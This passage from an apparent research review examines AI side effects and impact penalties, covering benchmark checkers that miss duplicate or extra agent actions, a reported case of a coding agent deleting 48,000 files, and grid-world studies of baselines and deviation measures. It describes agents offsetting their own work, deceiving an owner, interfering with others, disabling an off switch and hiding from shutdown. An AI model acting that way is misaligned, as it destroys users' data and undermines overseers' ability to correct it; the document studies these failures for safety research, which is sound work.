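In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two. The run still passed because the checker compared each request with the coworker's share but did not count the requests. Repeating the last write changed the stored data in five of the 16 types of task in the audit, and the checker missed the duplicate in two of those five. Adding a rule to count the new items fixed both.

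WorkArena tests agents on business software that runs in a web browser. Its form checker uses a script in the page to detect changes to fields outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the script's record of those changes. When the checker ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich filled in an extra field. Running it after every entry caught only some of the extra changes.

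Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner payments, and their rewards depend only on the checker's result. An agent that sent a duplicate request would therefore still get the full reward, so training would not correct the error.

Abrich planted these errors by hand after reading the checkers' code, so the counts do not show how often agents make them. The evidence from real agents is limited. In AppWorld's own test runs, 29 failed attempts sent the same payment request twice. Abrich also looked at 13 successful agent runs on the two affected types of task. In one, the agent was asked to add songs to a queue and also started playing music, which nobody had requested.

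### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The most detailed account, a Russian-language report by Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, is based on the developer's own description, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The original Reddit post is no longer available, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

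The project was software for analyzing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

The mirror contained 614 Windows *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files it found there, rather than deleting the junctions themselves. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror.

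Besides deleting the files, the script damaged the folder where Git, a program that records earlier versions of a project, kept the history the developer would normally have used to restore them. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

Of the four causes of neglect, this case best illustrates a failure to predict the effect. The agent seems to have expected the script to delete only the mirror. If so, comparing the script with doing nothing would not have revealed the danger to the live files. Counting the files first might have revealed the problem, since the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the old mirror held. The agent may also have failed to consider a safer method, but the published accounts don't describe the alternatives it considered.

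Other users reported similar losses in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reported losing about 240 gigabytes after redirecting several Windows folders to another drive. Such reports show that serious losses can occur outside tests, but not how often, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

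### Effects after the task ends

Nearly all these measurements stop when the task ends. SABench checks the agent's writes, and Chen and colleagues check the computer's state at the end of the run. Li lets delayed requests arrive, but the longest simulated delay is two hours. A check like this at the moment the robot puts the vase on the conveyor belt would find the vase intact and miss the later damage.

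A final check can sometimes detect a danger before it causes harm. About 23% of the tasks in VeriHarm-Bench involve loosening the permissions on files, for example by allowing every user of a computer to change them. The test detects the new permissions, but it cannot show whether anybody will misuse them, which could happen months later or never.

Authorization is also an imperfect guide to later harm. A user may tell an agent to delete old records that a colleague will need next month. The deletion would count as authorized, even though it causes more trouble than an unrequested comment on a ticket. Both benchmarks also count runs without weighing how serious the damage is, so losing 48,000 files would count the same as losing one.

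## Which default should an action be compared with?

An impact penalty replaces SABench's lists of authorized changes with a comparison. The agent loses points in proportion to how far its actions move the world from a baseline, whether or not anybody thought of the change beforehand. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the difference between those two states as a number, and the weight β sets how much that number counts against the reward. Suppose each broken object adds 1 to d, and β is 5. Walking through a vase would save time worth 1 point but incur a penalty of 5, so the agent goes around it. Making an omelette worth 50 points breaks three eggs, for a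 penalty of 15, so the agent still makes it.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the same structure but caps the task score at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while leaving the penalty uncapped. Without the cap, a powerful system could cause any amount of disruption if the gain in task score were large enough.

A designer can combine any baseline with any deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations to find out which choice caused which kind of bad behaviour. To compare baselines, it is enough to know that the deviation measure d is 0 when the two states are the same.

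### The world as the agent found it

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works well when the agent is the only thing that causes change. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of an agent that is penalized because a clock's hands moved, even though it never touched the clock.

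Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world set in a sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. On the way, it can either avoid the dish or push it off the belt by stepping into its square. Both routes take the same number of steps.

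The sushi is uneaten at the start. Once the customer eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent receives a penalty. Pushing the dish off the belt avoids that penalty and takes no extra time, so the agent does this and the customer doesn't get to eat. Preventing a change that others would have made, in order to keep the agent's penalty low, is called *interference*.

The researchers scored each agent on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the behaviour they wanted to avoid. With the starting state as the baseline, agents scored 0 under two of the three deviation measures, relative reachability and attainable utility. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so these two penalties made its behaviour worse. The third measure depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. It did not cause interference, but only because the agent could never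 return to the starting state. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to prefer either route.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave a formal test for this fault. The test sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the penalty (or an equivalent bonus) remains, and compares the default policy with every other policy. If any other policy scores higher, the agent has an incentive to interfere. An agent in the sushi restaurant with no goal to reach should have no reason to move, but with the starting state as its baseline, it would still gain by going to the dish.

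### Doing nothing since the start

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving the dish alone. With this baseline, agents came close to the best possible score in the sushi restaurant under all three deviation measures.

The 2020 paper found the same improvement with a different method, which rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. One version, which learned to estimate that ability, interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode. Excluding tasks that would have become impossible anyway reduced this to 0.05.

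"Doing nothing" can mean different things. In these experiments it is an action, *noop*, that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a world in which the AI was never switched on. To make this possible, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares what the world will probably be like if the signal arrives with what it will probably be like if the gas blocks it.

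The two versions differ if people react to the AI's presence, as they may even when a robot is idle. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI off so that nobody can see whether it is running. Then only its decisions can make the two worlds differ. They also note that owners whose AI failed to start would probably try again, so the world without the AI might soon contain it.

Both versions have a more serious fault, which appears when the task is to prevent something. In another of the 2018 grid worlds, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent goes through these steps:

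1. It takes the vase off the belt and collects the 50 points.
2. In the baseline world the vase stays on the belt and breaks. The actual vase is intact, so the agent pays a penalty on every step from then on.
3. It puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the two worlds match again, and the penalty stops.

If the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase is intact and 15 steps remain, it loses 15 points by keeping the vase safe. If it puts the vase back, it loses points only for the few steps until the vase breaks. It keeps its 50 points either way. Putting the vase back is an example of *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the results of its own task to return to the baseline.

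Krakovna and colleagues tried eight variants of the deviation measures with this baseline. Five led the agent to put the vase back, one did so only some of the time, and two avoided this problem by ignoring any change the agent could reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to avoid by putting it back. But these two variants also would not penalize any other reversible disruption, however inconvenient.

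Offsetting can also involve deceiving people. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of thought experiments, describes an AI that has to paint a car pink. The owner would normally notice the new colour and post about it online, which would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. The AI can bring the world closer to that baseline by tricking the owner into not noticing.

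### Doing nothing at the latest step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It keeps everything the agent has done up to the previous step and replaces only the latest action with doing nothing.

When the agent takes the vase off the belt, the vase is still on the belt in the baseline, so the agent may receive a single penalty when it collects the reward. On the next step, the vase is already safe in the baseline. If the agent waits, the actual state matches the baseline and the agent receives no penalty. Putting the vase back would gain it nothing and could bring a new penalty. In the sushi restaurant, the dish moves along the belt whether the agent acts or waits, so the agent again has no reason to touch it.

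If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, comparing only the next moment would miss the damage. Both groups of researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing more.

| Baseline | Sushi restaurant | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Usually leaves the sushi alone (0.8) | Almost always keeps the vase safe (0.98) |
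| Starting state | Takes the sushi away under two of three measures (0) | Keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back under five of eight variants |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe |

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own grid worlds. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. An agent that used inaction since the start as its baseline put a rescued vase back on its belt. An agent that used stepwise inaction and planned ahead passed all five tests.

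The top row of the table shows that an agent with no penalty behaves well in both worlds, so they test only whether a penalty introduces new problems. Krakovna and colleagues used a third world to test whether a penalty prevents damage. In that world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it, and the agent with no penalty took that route. The choice of baseline made no difference there. Relative reachability and attainable utility prevented the damage with all three baselines, and the cruder measure failed with all three.

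The experiments also had two advantages that a designer outside a simulator would lack. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and for each world the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent.

Each baseline also rests on an assumption about why the world is worth preserving, according to Turner and colleagues. The starting state suits a world already arranged as people want it, inaction since the start suits one that existing processes will arrange that way, and stepwise inaction suits one in which people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. *Conservative Agency* favours stepwise inaction, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it because the agent is penalised only once for each action and not at all for waiting.

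### When doing nothing is dangerous

A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize a self-driving car for spilling coffee inside the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Steering round the bend counts as a departure from the default. Lindner and colleagues add that the baseline of inaction since the start has the same problem if the AI takes over a car that is already moving.

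*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* gives a more alarming example. An AI has built most of a nuclear power plant that will soon start operating, but has not yet added the safety features. If the AI stops now, the plant will release dangerous radiation. With the stepwise baseline, the radiation is the default, so the AI is not penalised for stopping and may be penalised for finishing the job safely. This problem would not have arisen if the AI had built the safety features first, so the penalty depends on the order of the work as well as its result.

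Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe course of action. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues treat it as what happens by default, which may be bad. On their view, a bad outcome that the agent did not cause is not a side effect of its actions. This works if the baseline is inaction since the start, because an agent that had never acted would not have built the power plant. It does not work for the stepwise baseline, which counts the agent's own earlier actions as part of the default.

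One remedy is to replace inaction with a policy that people know to be safe. For the car, this could mean following the road. The coffee would stay in its cup under that default, so spilling it would count as a side effect. But "follow the road" makes sense only for vehicles, and Krakovna and colleagues expect such defaults to be hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a default for each application, though this takes time and is not always possible. They consider finding safe defaults for continuous control, such as driving, an unsolved problem that prevents the use of impact penalties there.

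Turner suggested training a simpler policy to serve as the default, in a comment on a post by Krakovna, who writes on LessWrong as Vika. The agent would then be penalized for departing from normal behaviour instead of from inaction. This would save the experts some work, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as normal, which is the kind of specification that impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

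### When the agent should undo its work

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) argues that some offsetting is desirable. For example, an agent that has to go to the shop must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside, so the agent should undo its own action by closing the door.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. In a simulation that starts when the door is opened, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing more, so the agent is penalized for the vase then, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the default already includes the open door and the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent's actions are compared with a house whose door never opened,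 which gives it a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to this older baseline, although one of its authors had helped to show in 2018 that it rewards offsetting.

It is hard to make the agent close the door without also making it put the vase back on the belt. The two cases differ because opening the door was only a means to the task, while saving the vase was its purpose. Lindner and colleagues propose distinguishing them with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This requires an accurate graph and a task with a definite goal, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward continuously.

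Vika offers two simpler remedies. A designer can reward every step on which the task remains done, so that an agent loses reward if it puts the vase back. Alternatively, the designer can restart the comparison each time the agent earns its task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the new default is a rescued vase. An agent on its way to the shop has not earned a reward yet, so its default is still the closed door. Restarting works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion. If the agent also earned a reward for getting through the doorway, the open door would become part of the default.

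Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding an agent continually after it finishes its task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes also has a reason to resist being switched off.

Naiff and Goel point out that the harm from undoing an action also depends on when it is undone. Closing a door a few seconds after opening it harms nobody, but reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a short series of actions and compares the whole series with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to close the door if that falls within the period, but no reason to undo older work.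 The comparison would still leave out any harm that occurs after the period ends.

### When every action changes a great deal

Lindner and colleagues also argue that inaction baselines can make doing nothing the agent's best choice. In a chaotic environment, a tiny disturbance grows into a large difference. A robot that crosses a yard moves some air, and the weather may be quite different weeks later as a result. Every action therefore has an enormous effect when compared with inaction. A large β makes the agent do nothing, while a β small enough to let it work may also be too small to prevent real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a shifted rain shower from a hurricane.

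Better prediction makes this worse, since an agent that can trace more consequences is penalized for more differences. The agent needs foresight to avoid side effects, so limiting its foresight is not an attractive solution. One partial remedy is to describe the world only in broad terms, such as average temperatures instead of the position of each gust, though chaos can affect broad features as well.

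Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a fickle voter, who votes for Alice partly because the breakfast included apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by that one vote. Comparing the two exact histories would make the AI responsible for the election result. But if Alice had about a 50% chance of winning with either breakfast, as far as anybody could predict, the difference in probability is close to zero.

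This answer depends on the AI being unable to predict the voter. If it knows that apricots for breakfast will get Alice elected, the probabilities are no longer equal, and it can choose the winner through its choice of breakfast. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* raises a concern even about the original example, because an AI that can tip many close decisions could have a lot of influence overall.

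Averaging over chance also hides which case the agent is in, such as whether a clumsy visitor is about to knock over the vase this time. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of nobody who had turned the comparison of probabilities into a working penalty.

### An assistant that has accepted a task

An assistant can let somebody down by doing nothing. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to file a tax return by Friday. The assistant agrees, and the user stops thinking about it. If nobody had ever switched the assistant on, the user would have filed the return. If the assistant had answered the request with an empty message, which is one of Naiff and Goel's examples of doing nothing, the user would probably have noticed and filed it. So if the assistant drops the task and the return is late, the lateness counts as the assistant's effect under either default.

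Under the stepwise baseline, this case works like the open door. On Monday, a simulation shows that the return will be late if the assistant agrees to the task and then does nothing. The assistant is penalized for this when it agrees, even if it later keeps its promise. By Thursday a late return is the default, so dropping the task adds no further penalty. Only the task reward then gives the assistant a reason to finish, and that reward may not reflect how much the user depends on the result.

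In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith also reject the idea that being unhelpful is automatically safe. They hold that failing to help usually has a downside, although the downside is sometimes worth accepting.

A more suitable default for the tax return is the world in which the assistant declined on Monday. Filing on time matches that world. Admitting on Wednesday that it cannot do the job departs from it only a little, because the user still has two days, while saying nothing until Saturday departs from it a lot. This default is inaction since the start, with the start set at the request, so it also brings back the incentive to offset. An assistant that recovers a photograph the user could not have recovered alone would have an incentive to delete it again to return to the baseline, unless its reward depends on the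 photograph still being there.

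## How is the size of an effect measured?

An impact penalty compares the actual world with a baseline world, and the designer also needs a deviation measure to turn the difference into a number. The measure should penalize breaking a vase more than moving it to another shelf, and breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but some obvious formulas do not.

### Counting physical changes

The most literal approach is to add up every physical difference the action makes. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that this fails because every action, like the robot crossing the yard, eventually has an enormous physical effect, and nearly all of it is unimportant. For example, nobody minds if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been.

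Looking only at large objects doesn't solve the problem. Naiff and Goel describe an argument by Stuart Armstrong in which an AI calculates that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. This supports Krakovna's view that a useful measure probably has to depend on human preferences.

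### Tracking chosen features

Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal, which they call "twenty billion questions", is to describe the world by a very long list of features. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every feature on the list has the same value in both. The penalty is

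max |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

Here X means that somebody switched the AI on, ¬X means that nobody did, and v is one complete set of values for all the features. The penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any v between the two cases. Suppose the only feature is whether the stock exchange closes up or down. If it closes up with probability 0.5 without the AI and 0.7 with it, the penalty is 0.2.

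Nobody has to measure the features, because the AI works with its own estimates of them. Their definitions can be crude. For example, a stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even though that wire would carry only noise if the exchange didn't exist. But the list must leave out anything tied too closely to the AI. The AI's own electricity consumption would immediately reveal that it was running, so the list could include the whole county's consumption instead, where the AI's share could go unnoticed.

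The list of features has to be long so that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing something on it. An AI that already controlled the world could still set every listed feature to its expected value and change everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein intend the penalty to stop the AI before it gains that much control.

The formula can miss large changes. With billions of features, any exact set of values is extremely unlikely in both cases, so all the differences may be close to zero even if the AI has changed a great deal. The penalty becomes large only if the AI makes some particular outcome likely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could also work. Naiff and Goel write one that compares the values themselves, taking the largest gap in any one feature and averaging over chance. This avoids the problem with tiny probabilities, but it requires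 a common scale for features as different as air pressure and share prices.

Somebody also has to write the list of features, and a vase that affects none of them is unprotected. But the features don't all have to be valuable in themselves. Naiff and Goel point out that the Moon disappearing would be a large impact even for people who don't care about the Moon, because of everything else it would affect. They also suggest that an AI could learn from people what counts as a large impact. This may be easier than learning what people value, since two people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a major event.

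### Whether the agent can go back

From 2018 onwards, Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues developed measures based on what a change makes possible or impossible for the agent afterwards. With these measures, nobody has to list the objects, such as vases, that the agent should leave intact.

Krakovna and colleagues start by defining how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

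N is the number of steps it takes the agent to get from x to y. The discount factor γ, which can be at most 1, makes distant states count as less reachable. E is the average over chance events, and "max" means the agent follows the policy that makes this average highest. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the agent can get to y at all.

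The simplest measure built on this is *unreachability*, which depends on how hard it is to return to the baseline:

UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. If a robot has moved a vase and needs ten steps to restore the baseline, the unreachability is about 0.10 when γ is 0.99, and 0 when γ is 1. If the robot breaks the vase, the unreachability is 1.

Since 1 is also the maximum, nothing the robot does after that can raise the penalty. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette already incurs the maximum penalty, so the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, adds that in a complex environment every action is in some sense irreversible. The penalty would then be at its maximum whatever the agent did.

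### Measuring lost options

*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of them. For each state x in S, the formula calculates how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, or 0 if x is no harder to reach. It then adds these values and divides by |S| to get the average over all states.

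Relative reachability compares states one by one, so gains don't cancel losses. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead, so the sushi survives and the vase breaks. The agent may have as many options as before, so a measure of its total control over the world could show no change. Relative reachability still counts a loss for every state with an intact vase, because the agent can no longer reach it.

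*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. The designer supplies n extra reward functions, called auxiliary reward functions, and the measure is

AU(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

Vᵣ(s) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get by optimizing the auxiliary reward function r from state s. The sum runs over all n of these functions. It uses the absolute value of each difference, so becoming better able to achieve a goal adds to the penalty just as becoming less able does.

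Suppose a room contains two vases that a robot can break but not repair. There are four states: both vases intact, only the left one intact, only the right one intact, and both broken. In the baseline, both are intact and the robot can reach all four states. This example ignores discounting to keep the numbers simple.

If the robot breaks the left vase, it can still reach two states: the one it is in, and the one with both vases broken. It has lost two states out of four, so relative reachability is 0.5. If it then breaks the right vase, only the current state is left. It has lost three out of four, and relative reachability is 0.75.

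For attainable utility, suppose one auxiliary reward function gives 1 point if the left vase is intact at the end of the day, and another gives 1 point if the right vase is. In the baseline, the robot can get 1 point from each. After it breaks the left vase, the attainable points differ from the baseline by 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. After it breaks both, they differ by 1 and 1, an average of 1. Unreachability is 1 in both cases because a single broken vase prevents a return to the baseline.

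The same calculation for a room with a hundred vases shows how differently the two better measures grow.

| What the robot breaks | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one goal per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vase of two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both vases of two | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| One vase of a hundred | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Ten vases of a hundred | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| All hundred vases | 1 | Almost 1 | 1 |

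Relative reachability counts combinations of intact and broken vases, and each breakage rules out half of the combinations that remain. The first broken vase adds 0.5 to the measured effect, however many vases there are, while the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. The measured effect is clearly larger for a hundred broken vases than for one, but almost the same for a hundred as for ten. The attainable utility measure rises evenly here only because someone made each vase a separate goal. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state in relative reachability by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback.

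### The box in the corner

In Krakovna and colleagues' grid world with the box, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The unreachability measure failed to prevent the agent from pushing the box into the corner, whichever baseline was used.

Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state. It can push the box back from the right, but then it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

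The other two measures distinguish the routes. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state in which the box is elsewhere unreachable. It also reduces what the agent could earn from any auxiliary reward function that favours those states. Pushing the box to the right makes far fewer states unreachable, so agents with either measure took the longer route.

### Where the auxiliary goals come from

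Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, so that the designer would not have to write one for every object the agent might damage, such as a vase. For each goal, they gave every state in their grid worlds a random score between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 goals, but found that as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve others. Someone who goes hiking, for example, can't get to the airport as quickly. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it becomes harder to make anything that requires the machine, including things nobody has thought of yet. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue several arbitrary goals will often also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

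A grid world is a favourable place to test this because it contains little besides the agent, the walls and a box or a vase. A goal that gives every state a random score will usually depend on where the box is. In a detailed description of a real room, most random goals might depend on dust and air currents, and breaking a vase could make little difference to them.

Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the total reward the agent could get from all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing for one step. Otherwise, doubling the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty even though the goals were the same. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the structure of the measure but replace the attainable rewards with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models. They add up how far each evaluator's score for an action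 differs from its score for a default action.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Relative reachability and attainable utility work in small worlds, but why should lost options matter in the first place? In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues answer that somebody may want the agent to do another task later in the same environment. A robot that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore give the agent a bonus for remaining able to do such tasks:

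bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each possible future task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability that task i will be requested, and it is the same for every task in the paper. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s, so it is the same quantity as reachability. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because 1 − γ is treated as the chance that the current task stops at any given step and a new one begins. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one.

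This bonus alone led agents to interfere with the sushi. To remove that incentive, the researchers imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state and attempts the same future task. The first agent gets its reward only when both have finished, so Vᵢ becomes the average of

γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the agent needs and n′ is the number the second agent needs. The agent gains nothing from being faster than the baseline allows, and nothing from keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway.

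Without randomness, this version gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. For each task, relative reachability subtracts the amount by which γⁿ falls short of γⁿ′, while the bonus is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The penalty and the bonus always add up to γⁿ′, which depends only on the baseline, so lowering the penalty raises the bonus by the same amount. In the room with two vases, the average value of future tasks is 1 in the baseline, 0.5 after one breakage and 0.25 after two. Subtracting the last two from 1 gives the relative reachability figures of 0.5 and 0.75. With randomness, the two methods can differ.

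Other researchers had already used a bonus for being able to return to the starting state, which is the special case of the future-task bonus with only one future task. The 2020 paper compared the two bonuses in the box world. The agent with the return bonus pushed the box into the corner in every episode, because it lost the bonus whichever way it pushed. The agent with the future-task bonus never did so when the program calculated the bonus exactly, but did so in about 22% of episodes when a small neural network estimated it. In a simpler world, where the agent could walk around a vase without doing anything irreversible, the return bonus worked too.

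Estimates matter because the exact calculations quickly become impossible. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. Two vases have 4 states and 16 ordered pairs, but a hundred vases have 2¹⁰⁰ states. The 2020 experiments used a sample of ten future tasks, and the 2018 paper suggests using a representative set of states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions another approach, in which a system learns which actions are irreversible from the order in which observations usually occur. For example, a vase is usually seen intact before it is seen broken. According to the same paper, researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' risky actions by testing finished systems.

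### Losses only, or gains as well

Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, while attainable utility penalizes gains as well. A designer can choose either rule for either measure. The reason to penalize gains is not obvious, since an agent that can do more seems more useful.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains because people also need to be able to correct the agent. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off to fix a mistake in its reward function. The agent will soon be unable to achieve any goal if it does nothing, but it will still be able to achieve many if it hides in the factory. Hiding is therefore a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. A penalty on all changes would discourage the agent from hiding and also from switching itself off unprompted.

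Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world where the agent can disable its off switch to have time to reach its goal. When the baseline was inaction since the start, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when only losses counted, but not when all changes counted. When the baseline was the starting state, no version disabled the switch, probably because doing so was irreversible.

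In a comment on Barnett's post, Turner describes attainable utility preservation as a way to design an agent that achieves its goal without gaining or losing power. He distinguishes an AI's ability to do the right thing from people's ability to get it to do so. For example, a thief could easily return a stolen television, but the owner may be unable to make the thief return it.

Penalizing gains also makes the agent less useful. Suppose there are three vases, one of them in a locked cupboard, and the auxiliary goals are to polish each one. If the robot picks up the key, its ability to polish the third vase rises from 0 to 1. A penalty on losses alone would be 0, but a penalty on all changes, averaged over the three goals, would be 0.33, the same as for breaking one of the other vases. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the box and off-switch experiments, notes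 that penalizing all changes can hinder an agent from making improvements that people want.

### Abilities the measure leaves out

All measures based on reachability or attainable utility depend on what the agent itself can do. A robot could put both vases on a shelf that only it can reach and keep all its own options, even though the people in the house could no longer use the vases. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that an agent should also consider the future welfare and abilities of others in its environment, with a setting for how much these count relative to its own. The robot would then have a reason to leave the vases where people can reach them, but it would need to know, or learn, what other people can do and what matters to them.

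Armstrong raises a related objection in *Subagents and impact measures*. An agent might set up another system far more capable than itself. If that system acts independently, its abilities don't count as the agent's, so a penalty on the agent's gains in power may miss them. Naiff and Goel regard this as one example of a wider problem, since an agent could also persuade a person to act on its behalf.

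The objection applies to penalties on gains. According to Armstrong, an agent can't become weaker than a penalty on losses permits by setting up another system, so relative reachability in its usual form still works as intended. Naiff and Goel are less reassured, because an agent that obtains great power this way can cause enormous changes and still keep all its own options open, which is all that a penalty on losses requires. They consider feature-based measures less vulnerable, because these count a change in the air pressure in Dhaka no matter which system caused it.

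In a comment on Barnett's post, Turner also suggests a narrower version of attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for becoming more or less able to achieve its own main goal. An agent that makes paperclips would be penalized for becoming much better at making paperclips. This addresses the most likely reason for seeking power, but it still measures only what the agent itself can do, so Armstrong's objection remains. It also protects much less against ordinary side effects, because breaking a vase doesn't make a robot worse at fetching boxes.

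## How can the comparison catch harm that arrives late?

When the robot puts the vase on the moving conveyor belt, the vase stays whole for two more steps. An impact penalty that covers only the next step never counts the damage. Just after the robot lets go, the vase is intact, as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The robot could still take it off the belt, so measures based on what the robot can do barely change. On the next step, the stepwise inaction baseline already includes the vase on the belt, because it replaces only the latest action with inaction. When the vase breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. In a similar example from Vika, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, and a broken vase is the default outcome by the time the vase hits the ground.

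### Letting the simulation run on

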